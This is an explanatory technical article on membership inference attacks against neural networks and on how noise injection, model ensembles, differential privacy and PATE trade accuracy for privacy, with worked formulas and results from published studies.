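# Noise injection and model ensembling as defences against membership inference in deep neural networks, and their cost in accuracy

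## What membership inference is and how a defence is measured

A membership inference attack guesses whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a patient's X-ray, and submits it to the model to examine the output. Records from the training data are *members* and all others are *non-members*. The attack is possible because a neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to fit its training examples, and it usually fits them a little better than new ones. Reza Shokri and colleagues described the attack for machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). Their attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, and most later work keeps that restriction.

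Besides training more carefully, model owners have two broad ways to make members and non-members harder to tell apart. They can add random noise at some point between the training data and the model's answer, or they can use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one prediction. Noise tends to lower accuracy and ensembles tend to raise it, so researchers have also tried using both. Judging the result requires measuring both accuracy and privacy, and privacy is much harder to measure correctly.

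### Why membership can be sensitive

Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, attacked networks of the kind that drug companies use to predict the properties of molecules. One network, trained on 859 molecules, predicted whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. They identified 23 of the 859 from the network's outputs alone, without mistaking any outside molecule for a training molecule. Random guessing would have found about 2. They found 100 when they allowed ten such mistakes, and 53 with no mistakes when they combined two kinds of attack.

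A company that tests a molecule is probably interested in it, so a rival who can query such a network through a web service could learn what the company is working on. Of the 23 molecules, 21 belonged to the rarer class, which in many screening datasets holds the compounds that matter. The researchers had trained the networks with the usual precautions against overfitting (fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones). Their attack relied on the attacker having similar molecules, so it may fail for novel chemistry. It also found a smaller share of the molecules in larger datasets.

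In medicine, the fact that a person's data was used to train a model can itself be sensitive. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so anyone who shows that a person's blood test was included learns that the person has cancer. The same discovery might be harmless if the model were trained on the general population.

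### From a confidence threshold to a likelihood ratio

A classifier returns a probability for each class, and $p$ is the probability it gives to a record's correct class. In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a threshold and calls every record with a higher $p$ a member. (Papers usually state this in terms of the loss, $-\log p$, which is low when $p$ is high.) The attack needs one query per record and no training. Its weakness is that it treats all records as equally difficult. A clear photograph of a truck gets a high $p$ from any decent network, whether or not the photograph was in the training data.

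Shokri and colleagues improved on this with shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so they can train a second classifier to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target model's outputs. The classifier learns how outputs for members of a given class generally look, but it still doesn't learn what output to expect for a particular record.

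The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, fills that gap. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, train many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without. For each shadow model they compute the score

$$\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which spreads probabilities near 0 and 1 out over the whole number line and makes their distribution roughly Gaussian. They then fit one Gaussian to the scores from the models that trained on the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and another to the scores from the models that did not. Last, they query the target model once, obtain its score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and compute

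$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid \mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid \mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

A large $\Lambda$ means that the observed score would be much more likely if the record were a member than if it were not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test detects more members at a given rate of wrongly labelling non-members as members than a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA approximates this test by using a single number per model and assuming a Gaussian distribution.

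An invented example shows how $\Lambda$ differs from a plain threshold on $p$. Suppose the shadow models' scores for a confusing picture average 4 when they trained on it and 0 when they did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model's score is 3 ($p\approx0.953$), then $\Lambda=e^{4}\approx55$, which is strong evidence of membership. If the averages for an easy picture are 6.2 and 6.0 and the target's score is 6.1 ($p\approx0.998$), then $\Lambda=1$, which is no evidence of membership, although a threshold on $p$ would rank the easy picture as the more likely member.

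Label-only attacks need less information than any of these, since the attacker sees only the predicted class. The attacker sends several altered copies of a record (shifted, flipped or slightly noisy) and counts how often the model still gets the class right, because predictions on members tend to stay correct under more alteration. Ignoring the probabilities discards useful evidence when the model is undefended, but it helps against confidence masking, a family of defences that distort the probabilities without changing the predicted class. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that standard LiRA can fail against such a defence while a label-only attack still succeeds. A low LiRA score is therefore weak evidence for any defence that works by disturbing the outputs.

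### Average success and confident success

Every attack here gives each record a score and labels the records that score above some threshold as members. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. A lower threshold raises both. The attack AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, and it summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. TPR at 0.1% FPR is the share of members that the attack identifies when the threshold is high enough that it mislabels at most 0.1% of non-members.

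The two measures can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose there are 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and an attack scores 100 of the members above everybody else and the remaining records at random. Its AUC is $0.01\times1+0.99\times0.5=0.505$, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, yet the attacker can identify those 100 members without error. A second attack could reach the same AUC by raising every member's score very slightly. With Gaussian scores, it would be useless at 0.1% FPR because it would flag about 11 members and 10 non-members.

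Carlini and colleagues found the same split in practice on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as ships, trucks and birds. They attacked a network that classified 92% of new images correctly. The loss threshold guessed membership correctly 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, but at the extremes of loss it was reliable only for identifying non-members. It was right every time among the 1% of images with the highest loss, but only 48% of the time among the 1% with the lowest loss, which it ranks as most likely to be members.

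They then reran the older attacks alongside LiRA under the same conditions. CIFAR-100, in the last column, is a dataset of the same size with 100 classes. The "threshold per record" attack also uses shadow models, and sets each record's loss threshold midway between its average loss as a member and as a non-member.

| Attack | Correct guesses on an equal mix, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
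|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models and a trained classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Threshold per record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Setting a separate loss threshold for each record gives lower average accuracy than using one threshold for all records, but at a low false-positive rate it finds members that the single threshold cannot. Any defence evaluated only by average accuracy or AUC, as many were before 2021, should therefore be re-examined.

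### The most exposed record

Aerni and colleagues object to TPR at 0.1% FPR because it is still an average over a dataset. They imagine a "name and shame" defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Over a dataset of 50,000 records, the attacker's TPR exceeds the FPR by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points. The defence therefore scores well, and would score better on a larger dataset, even though it gives that one person no protection.

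To see how far real networks resemble this caricature, they used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Every image was thus a member for about half of the models and a non-member for the rest. For each image separately, they set the attack's threshold so that it falsely accused the image in at most 0.1% of the runs without it, and then counted how often it caught the image in the runs that included it. For the most exposed image the answer was 99.9%. The conventional measurement, over the whole dataset at once, gave about 4%. (That is lower than LiRA's 8.4% in the table, but Aerni and colleagues used 64 shadow models there instead of 256.)

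The images most exposed to membership inference are odd ones, such as people labelled "truck", a boat on land, or an aeroplane without wings. A network cannot predict such a label from the other training images, so it has to memorise the image to get the label right. Its output for that image then changes sharply depending on whether the image was in the training set.

Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical. Even observing a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% for one record takes on the order of 1,000 training runs. Testing many records together requires fewer models, but including less exposed records understates the risk to the most exposed one. When Aerni and colleagues measured the 500 most exposed real images as a group, the true-positive rate was only 63%, because exposure falls quickly below the very top. They therefore plant canaries, artificial records that stand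 in for the most exposed one. For ordinary training, they give 500 images random wrong labels. With 64 models, each trained on a random half of the canaries, the attacker makes 32,000 guesses. Half of those concern an absent canary, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives, which is enough to count. The result came close to the curve for the single most exposed real image.

Canaries have to suit the defence. If the tester used many examples of boats on land, the network would learn the pattern and they would stop being odd. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they contain no pattern to learn. But if a defence learns its features without using labels, a wrong label has little effect, and the tester must find another kind of odd record. Aerni and colleagues add that the tester should also adapt the attack to the defence. When they did all this for five empirical defences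 (defences supported by tests against attacks, not by a proof), they measured about ten times more leakage than the usual evaluation had found.

Knolle and colleagues brought record-level measurement to seven medical datasets and found a cheaper route to it. They trained 200 models per dataset and used LiRA's own Gaussian assumption to write the AUC for a single record as

$$\text{AUC}(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{in}}+\sigma^2_{\text{out}}}}\right),$$

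where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the confusing picture in the invented example above, this gives 0.998, and for the easy picture 0.556. In every medical dataset a small group of patients had scores close to 1 while the AUC over all records stayed close to 0.5. Larger models made it worse. On a set of skin photographs, no patient reached a score of 0.95 with the smallest network, and about one in ten did with a large pre-trained one, which was also much better at diagnosis. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle told the magazine behind Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

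### The guarantee that differential privacy gives

All the measurements so far depend on the attacks that someone thought to try. Differential privacy replaces them with a proof. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

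Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can shift the probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Let $D$ contain the target record, let $D'$ lack it, and let $S$ be all the results at which the attacker would answer "member". The left side is then the attacker's TPR for that record and the probability on the right is the FPR, so

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

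This holds for each record separately, however unusual, and for every possible attack. Aerni and colleagues estimated the same record-level quantity with their 20,000 models.

The strength of the bound depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so an attacker with an FPR of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members (ignoring $\delta$, which is normally tiny). At $\varepsilon=8$ the factor is about 2,981, so the bound on TPR at 0.1% FPR is 298%, which excludes nothing. It limits the attacker only when the FPR is below about 0.034%, and at an FPR of 0.001% it allows a TPR of 3%. Real attacks on a model with $\varepsilon=8$ may achieve far less than the bound permits, but the evidence for safety then again comes from testing.

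To reach a given $\varepsilon$, the owner first calculates the sensitivity of some quantity, which is the most that one record can change it, and then adds noise in proportion to that sensitivity. The unit of protection also matters. Knolle and colleagues trained models with record-level guarantees and found that stronger protection lowered the risk to patients throughout. At $\varepsilon=1$, however, a few patients were still easier to identify than the record-level bound allows. The proof was still valid, because it covers a single record and these patients had each contributed several.

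### Where noise enters and how models combine

An owner can add noise to the training inputs, the gradients, the vote counts if several models vote on the class, or the finished outputs. Gradients are the corrections that each batch of records makes to the parameters, and DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, adds noise to them. Noise in the inputs or gradients changes the parameters, so it still protects if someone publishes the network. Noise in the votes or outputs helps only while the owner keeps the underlying models private.

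Ensembles differ in which data each model trains on. In a deep ensemble, all the networks train on the same data from different random starts, and the owner averages their outputs. Averaging removes the random variation between runs, but every network has trained on every record, so the average still reflects whatever they all memorised. Other ensembles train each model on only part of the data. If the parts overlap, some models have not trained on a given record, and a system called SELENA uses only those models to make predictions for it. If the parts are disjoint, each record can influence only one model, and so one vote. The sensitivity is then small, so a little noise is enough to hide the record's influence, but each model has only a fraction of the data to learn from.

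Claims about accuracy need a named baseline. An ensemble of noisy models can be much more accurate than a single noisy model and still be less accurate than a single undefended network.

### How serious the threat is

Official bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and Britain's data protection regulator consider membership inference a possible breach of confidentiality. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) think the danger is overrated and doubt that it justifies defences that reduce accuracy.

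Part of their case is arithmetic. Tests normally use equal numbers of members and non-members, while in the world at large most candidates are non-members. If a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, the attacker's precision, meaning the share of accusations that are correct, is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

LiRA has a true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, if half the candidates are members, 98.8% of the records it flags are members. This precision falls to 90% when one candidate in ten is a member, and to 46% when one in a hundred is.

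Jebreel and colleagues set five conditions for a membership inference attack to be a genuine threat. The data must allow a sensitive disclosure. The target model must not be overfitted, which they define as a gap of at most ten points between training and test accuracy, and its accuracy must be within 5% of the best available. The attack must reach 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member, and it must need only a reasonable amount of computation. They checked 13 well-known attacks on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Overfitting could be judged for 37 combinations, 10 of which used a target that was not overfitted, and accuracy could be judged for 50, 12 of which used a competitive target. Sixteen of the 61 combinations passed the precision test, and 8 of the 13 attacks needed heavy computation. No attack met all five conditions at once.

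They also describe a "membership paradox". If the training data cover only part of a population, the target can plausibly deny being in the data, because a match could always be another person with the same known attributes. Membership is not secret if the data cover the whole population.

Some of this is persuasive, especially the point about precision. The paradox seems weaker, because it applies to an attacker who knows a few attributes such as age and postcode, but hardly to one who holds a person's X-ray, which nobody else shares. The condition on computation is also strict, since it counts any attack with two or more extra models as computationally demanding. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 would take about a day. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models with a single ready-made reference model and no graphics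 processor, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Members and non-members came from different hospitals in that test, which makes the figures hard to compare with others.

Memorisation can also cause harm without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), which builds on the work of Knolle and colleagues, reports that training on a patient's past records shifts the model's predictions for that patient's future records, in some cases even after the patient's health has changed. The paper warns of misdiagnoses.

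The sceptics' most useful evidence for choosing a defence is an experiment by Jebreel et al. (2026), reported in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks before and after applying ordinary measures against overfitting, such as altering the training images more heavily and using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The measures cut LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR from 10.3% to 2.7% and raised test accuracy from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a network pre-trained on a large public image collection lowered the TPR to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 97.0%. On CIFAR-100, the measures against overfitting alone lowered accuracy by about one point, while pre-training raised it to fourteen points above the original network's.

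Beating only the 93.6% network is therefore weak evidence for a noisy or combined defence. But these figures are averages over the dataset and do not measure the risk to the most exposed images. Knolle and colleagues had also taken steps against overfitting, and still found patients whom an attacker could identify almost every time.

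## What averaging several noisy models does to accuracy and privacy

An owner who adds noise to a model's output to hide individual records can recover some accuracy by building several noisy models and averaging their outputs, because the random errors partly cancel. But averaging also reduces the noise for an attacker. Whether the owner gains overall depends mainly on which records each model trained on. This can be calculated exactly in the simplest case, where each model outputs a single number and the owner adds Gaussian noise to it.

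### Privacy loss as the distance between two Gaussians

Suppose that one record can change the output by at most $\Delta$ (the sensitivity) and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who knows everything except whether the record was in the training data then has to choose between two bell curves of width $\sigma$, with centres at most $\Delta$ apart. Measured in units of the noise, that distance is

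$$\mu=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}.$$

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) formalises this picture. A procedure is $\mu$-Gaussian differentially private if detecting whether the data included any one record is at least as hard as deciding whether a single draw came from $\mathcal N(0,1)$ or $\mathcal N(\mu,1)$.

The limit on an attacker follows in two steps. The best test answers "member" when the draw exceeds some threshold $t$. A non-member's draw exceeds it with probability $1-\Phi(t)$, so $t=-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$. A member's draw exceeds it with probability $1-\Phi(t-\mu)$, and substituting for $t$ gives

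$$\text{TPR}=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})+\mu\big).$$

At 0.1% FPR, $\Phi^{-1}(0.001)\approx-3.09$, so with $\mu=1$ the attacker can identify at most $\Phi(-2.09)$, or 1.8%, of members. Dong and colleagues regard $\mu\le0.5$ as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private.

This bound is much tighter than the one from a single pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, calculate that $\mu=1$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=4.4$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. With that pair, the earlier inequality limits TPR at 0.1% FPR only to about 8%. For $\mu=2$, the corresponding $\varepsilon=10$ gives no useful limit at that FPR, although the true limit is 13.8%. For this reason, *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends reporting $\mu$ instead of $\varepsilon$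 at a fixed $\delta$.

### Models trained on the same records

Suppose $k$ models each output the same quantity $f(D)$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The averaged noise has variance $k\sigma^2/k^2=\sigma^2/k$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt k$, so averaging four models halves the standard deviation.

Averaging doesn't shrink the record's effect, however. The record moves all $k$ outputs by $\Delta$ in the same direction, so it moves their average by $\Delta$ as well. The privacy loss becomes

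$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma/\sqrt k}=\sqrt k\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}=\sqrt k\,\mu.$$

An attacker who sees all $k$ outputs separately can do no better than one who sees only their average. The outputs form a single point in $k$-dimensional space. The record moves this point by $\Delta$ along every axis, a distance of $\sqrt k\,\Delta$ along the diagonal, while the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The ratio of distance to noise is therefore $\sqrt k\,\mu$, the same as for the average. Dong and colleagues prove the general rule that releases with losses $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ have a combined loss of $\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_k^2}$.

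If one model has $\mu=1$, the average of four has $\mu=2$, and the upper bound on the share of members an attacker can identify at a 0.1% false-positive rate rises from 1.8% to 13.8%.

The average of the four outputs has the same distribution as a single output with noise $\sigma/2$. It is equally accurate and private, so the owner could have got the same result by training one model and adding less noise. Fixing the total privacy loss at $\mu=1$ in advance doesn't help either, because each of the four models then needs noise $2\sigma$, and averaging reduces that to $\sigma$, the noise a single model would have needed.

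Careless privacy accounting makes an ensemble of noisy models less accurate than a single one. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates*, studied how precisely an attacker could reconstruct a record's value from repeated noisy averages under a fixed total privacy budget. With accounting suited to Gaussian noise, the number of releases did not change the order of the attacker's error. The older rule of basic composition divides $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ equally among the $k$ releases. The noise variance required for each release then grows like $k^2\log k$, but averaging reduces the variance only by a factor of $k$. By their formula, four releases at a total $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ leave the average with about 4.5 times the noise variance of a single release, which increases the error for legitimate users as well as for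 the attacker.

### Models trained on separate records

Suppose the owner divides the records into $k$ disjoint parts and trains one model on each, and that each model's output has a fixed range of width $\Delta$, as a vote for or against a class does. One record can then change only one model, and can move that model's output by at most $\Delta$. *Unbiased Statistical Estimation and Valid Confidence Intervals Under Differential Privacy* (2021) describes this method, known as sample-and-aggregate, which runs any procedure on disjoint subsets, bounds the outputs, and combines them with a function of known sensitivity, such as the mean.

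If the owner publishes all four noisy outputs, the attacker looks at the one that the record could have influenced, and $\mu$ stays at 1. If the owner publishes only the average, the record moves it by at most $\Delta/4$ and the noise is $\sigma/2$. The loss is then

$$\frac{\Delta/k}{\sigma/\sqrt k}=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt k}=0.5,$$

and the bound on TPR falls to about 0.5%. Both the noise and the privacy loss have halved. The other three models contribute noise to the average but no information about the record, so the result depends on keeping the individual outputs secret.

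Schamoni, Hagmann and Riezler (2022), in *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis*, divided the data as far as possible, training one network per patient to predict sepsis in intensive care on a severity scale from 0 to 4. They had about 638 training patients in each of four data splits, and a selection procedure kept an average of 40 networks that were accurate and made different mistakes. They added noise from a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian. On this scale, $\varepsilon=1$ for one query requires noise with a standard deviation of about 5.7 on a single model's output, which would obscure the prediction, but only 0.14 on the average of 40 models.

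Before any noise was added, the ensemble also predicted better than one network trained on all the patients. Its AUC for sepsis four hours before onset was 76.2%, against 70.8% for the single network. The difference at twelve hours was smaller and not statistically significant. Under stricter privacy budgets, the ensemble kept its accuracy down to values of $\varepsilon$ about a hundred times smaller than the single network did.

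The privacy evidence is less convincing. Schamoni and colleagues found no leakage from the ensemble even at $\varepsilon=1{,}000$, but their attack compared each patient's loss with the average training loss, and a single loss threshold is poor at finding the most exposed records. Their proof treats the choice of networks as fixed, but that choice depended on patients' data, so changing one patient's data could change which other networks are in the average. Each query also uses up more of the privacy budget. PATE, in which models trained on separate data vote with added noise, limits this by using the votes to train a student model.

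### Why the gain can disappear

The halving of $\mu$ relied on an output range that stays the same however few records a model has, whereas a mean becomes more sensitive to each record as the number of records falls. If 1,000 patients each have a measurement between 0 and 100, changing one patient's measurement can move the mean by at most 0.1. If the patients are split into four groups of 250, the same change can move one group's mean by up to 0.4, because each patient has four times the weight. Averaging the four group means divides that by four, which returns it to 0.1.

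*Balance is key* (2020) gives the sensitivity of a mean of $N$ values between $-B$ and $B$ as $2B/N$. Dividing the data into $k$ equal parts multiplies the sensitivity of each part's mean by $k$, and averaging those means divides it by $k$ again, because the average of equal groups' means is the overall mean. The standard deviation of the averaged noise is still $\sigma/\sqrt k$, so the privacy loss is $\sqrt k\,\mu$, the same as for models trained on the same records. If the values are unbounded, *Average-Case Averages* (2019) points out that the sensitivity of the mean is infinite, so no finite amount of noise calibrated to it is enough.

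The table compares the designs for $k=4$, with noise $\sigma$ on each model's output and $\Delta/\sigma=1$. In the last row, $\Delta$ is the sensitivity of the mean over all records.

| What the owner publishes | Largest effect of one record | Noise | $\mu$ | Bound on TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy output | $\Delta$ | $\sigma$ | 1 | 1.8% |
| Average of four models, same records | $\Delta$ | $\sigma/2$ | 2 | 13.8% |
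| Four separate outputs of fixed range, disjoint records | $\Delta$, in one output | $\sigma$ on each | 1 | 1.8% |
| Only the average of those four outputs | $\Delta/4$ | $\sigma/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Average of four means, disjoint records | $\Delta$ | $\sigma/2$ | 2 | 13.8% |

A neural network probably falls somewhere between a vote and a mean. The bounded case assumes that one record can swing a model's output across its entire range even when the model trains on all the data, so training on a smaller share cannot increase that record's effect. Most records have a much smaller effect, which grows as the training set shrinks. If the effect on one model grows by a factor $c$, the average of four has $\mu=c/2$, where $\mu=1$ is the privacy loss for one model trained on everything with noise $\sigma$. When $c$ reaches 4, as it does for the mean, averaging has no advantage over publishing that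 one model with noise $\sigma/2$.

*Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Farokhi and Kaafar, 2020) proves that membership leakage tends to zero as the training set grows, which suggests that models trained on small shares of the data leak more. The proof assumes a unique best setting of the parameters, but deep networks generally have many equivalent ones, so the result is only a guide and doesn't give a value for $c$. Smaller shares also reduce each model's accuracy, and the table doesn't include this loss.

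### An attacker who doesn't know the other records

All these bounds assume an attacker who knows every record except the one in question. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, consider this too pessimistic for, say, a hospital where only trusted staff have access to the data. Their attacker knows the trained model and the population the records came from, but does not know the training set and cannot plant records in it. They keep the same curve relating TPR to FPR and its parameter $\mu$, but require it to hold only against this weaker attacker, who tests records drawn at random from the population.

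The change matters because the other training records now act as noise. In each step, training averages the gradients from a batch of $n$ records. An attacker who knows the other $n-1$ gradients can subtract them and recover the last one exactly, so differential privacy requires added noise. Leemann and colleagues' attacker doesn't know them. One record moves the average by roughly $1/n$ of its gradient, while the average itself varies from batch to batch by about $1/\sqrt n$ of the usual spread between gradients. The ratio gives

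$$\mu_{\text{step}}\approx\sqrt{K/n},$$

where $K$ is the squared size of the record's gradient, measured against that usual spread. This is the large-batch form of their more exact formula. Added noise has the same effect as a larger batch.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100, adjusting only the 650 parameters of its last layer. Privacy targets above $\mu=0.86$ required no added noise, so the network kept its full accuracy. At $\mu=0.86$, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a true positive rate of at most 1.3%. For most values of $\mu$, the models were more accurate than models with differential privacy at the same $\mu$. Differential privacy always implies the weaker guarantee used here for the same $\mu$, so the weaker guarantee never needs more noise.

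The small number of parameters makes the method look better than it would on a larger network. $K$ tends to be about as large as the number of parameters, so with a batch of 1,000 and no noise, $\mu_{\text{step}}$ would be about 0.8 for 650 parameters and about 100 for ten million. The guarantee also averages over records. An odd image has an unusually large gradient, and the formula covers it only if $K$ is set high enough. The researchers tested their bounds with $K$ equal to the number of parameters, which is roughly its average under their assumptions. That choice could still leave some records exposed, like those Aerni and colleagues found with their 20,000 models.

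The weaker attacker also changes the arithmetic of ensembles. If all $k$ models train on the same records, the uncertainty about those records is common to all of them, and averaging cannot remove it. In the linear case, with $s^2$ for the variance that comes from the unknown records, the privacy loss of the average is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/k}}.$$

Against such an attacker, the $\sqrt k$ rule overstates the increase in privacy loss. If the two sources of variance are equal, averaging four models raises the loss by a factor of about 1.26 instead of 2.

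### What the linear case leaves out

So far the models have differed only in their added noise. Real networks also differ in their random starts, and averaging reduces that variation too. Schamoni and colleagues use a standard formula for the mean squared error of an ensemble. For $k$ equally weighted models with equal errors, it becomes

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{k}C_{\text{own}}+\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)C_{\text{shared}},$$

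where $C_{\text{own}}$ is the mean squared error of one model and $C_{\text{shared}}$ is the average product of two models' errors. Mistakes that all the models make survive the averaging, and the rest shrink.

In an invented example, a single undefended network has an error of 9, of which 5 is common to all such networks and 4 comes from its random start. Noise for a given $\mu$ adds 4, making 13. Four networks trained on the same records with the same total $\mu$ each need a noise variance of 16, which averaging reduces to 4. Averaging also reduces the part from random starts to 1, so the ensemble's error is 10, lower than the single noisy network's but higher than the single undefended network's. If the privacy noise added only 2, the ensemble's error would be 8, lower than both, though still higher than an undefended ensemble's error of 6.

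The example assumes that extra noise only adds to the output. DP-SGD adds noise at every step of training, where too much of it can stop a network from learning useful features, and averaging cannot restore features that none of the networks learned. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five networks that shared one privacy budget, which left each network with roughly $\varepsilon/\sqrt5$. They studied classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, and scored how far each classifier's choice of questions to decline fell short of the best possible choice, given its overall accuracy, so lower scores are better.

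On CIFAR-10 without noise, the ensemble scored 0.007 and a single network 0.019, where lower is better. The ensemble was only slightly better at $\varepsilon=7$, and at $\varepsilon=1$ it was worse, scoring 0.222 against 0.205. It was also worse at $\varepsilon=1$ on two of the other three datasets. These scores don't measure accuracy directly, but they are consistent with the idea that splitting the privacy budget between networks can reduce accuracy more than averaging improves it. Combining intermediate versions of one network from a single training run did better, scoring 0.152. The DP-SGD guarantee already covers those versions, so using them causes no further privacy loss.

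*A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) reports that predictors trained on synthetic copies of census-type records, generated with $\varepsilon=1.5$, improved almost every time the number of copies rose. One of the two generators had to divide its privacy budget among the copies, so by the linear argument, making more of them should not have helped. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which change a great deal with small changes in their training data, gained the most, so much of the benefit probably came from averaging out the predictors' own instability.

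## PATE, in which models trained on separate data vote with added noise

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) combines an ensemble, disjoint data and noise in a single training procedure. It produces a classifier that the owner can publish with a differential privacy guarantee. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced it. The procedure has four steps:

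1. The owner splits the private records into $n$ disjoint parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each part. A teacher can be any kind of classifier.
2. The owner takes an unlabelled public input, such as a photograph that anyone may see, and runs every teacher on it. The vote count $n_j$ is the number of teachers that predict class $j$.
3. The owner adds a separate random number to each count and keeps only the class with the highest noisy count,

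$$\text{label}=\arg\max_j\left\{n_j+\text{Lap}(1/\gamma)\right\},$$

where $\text{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is Laplace noise of scale $1/\gamma$. A smaller $\gamma$ means more noise.

4. After labelling some hundreds or thousands of public inputs this way, the owner trains a new model, the student, on those labels. The owner publishes the student and keeps the teachers secret.

The teachers themselves are unprotected and may memorise their records. The protection comes from the vote, because each record belongs to one teacher and can change only one vote per input. The proof holds however that vote changes, so an owner can protect a whole patient, not just one record, by giving all of the patient's records to the same teacher. Like PATE, SELENA keeps each record away from some of its models, but it adds no noise.

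The student trains on a fixed number of answers from the teachers, and only those answers use up the privacy budget. Once the student is trained, querying it any number of times or inspecting its parameters does not increase the privacy loss.

### Why a clear vote costs less privacy

Suppose that 250 teachers split their votes between two classes and that $\gamma=0.05$, so the noise has scale 20. The noise reverses a lead of $x$ votes if the runner-up's random number exceeds the winner's by more than $x$. For two independent Laplace draws, the probability of this is

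$$\frac{2+\gamma x}{4e^{\gamma x}}.$$

The noise has a 0.32% chance of reversing a vote of 190 to 60, where the lead is 130, and a 38% chance of reversing a vote of 130 to 120, where the lead is 10.

Changing one record can move one vote from one class to the other, which changes the lead by two. If the lead falls from 130 to 128, the chance that noise reverses the result rises from 0.32% to 0.35%. If it falls from 10 to 8, the chance rises from 37.9% to 40.2%, an increase nearly 80 times as large. An attacker who sees the label therefore learns much less about the record when the lead is large.

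A clear vote is also more likely to be right, because the noise rarely changes the result and teachers trained on separate records are less likely to agree on a mistake than on the correct class. They can still share a mistake if all their data contain the same error. The labels with the smallest privacy loss are therefore usually the most useful for training.

Papernot and colleagues built this into their privacy accounting. By their theorem, each label satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon=2\gamma=0.1$ in the worst case, although they also quote 0.05. Adding up worst cases gives $\varepsilon\approx5.8$ for 100 labels at $\delta=10^{-5}$ and about 26 for 1,000 labels at $\delta=10^{-6}$. When they accounted for the actual votes in their experiments, these totals fell to 2.04 and 8.19.

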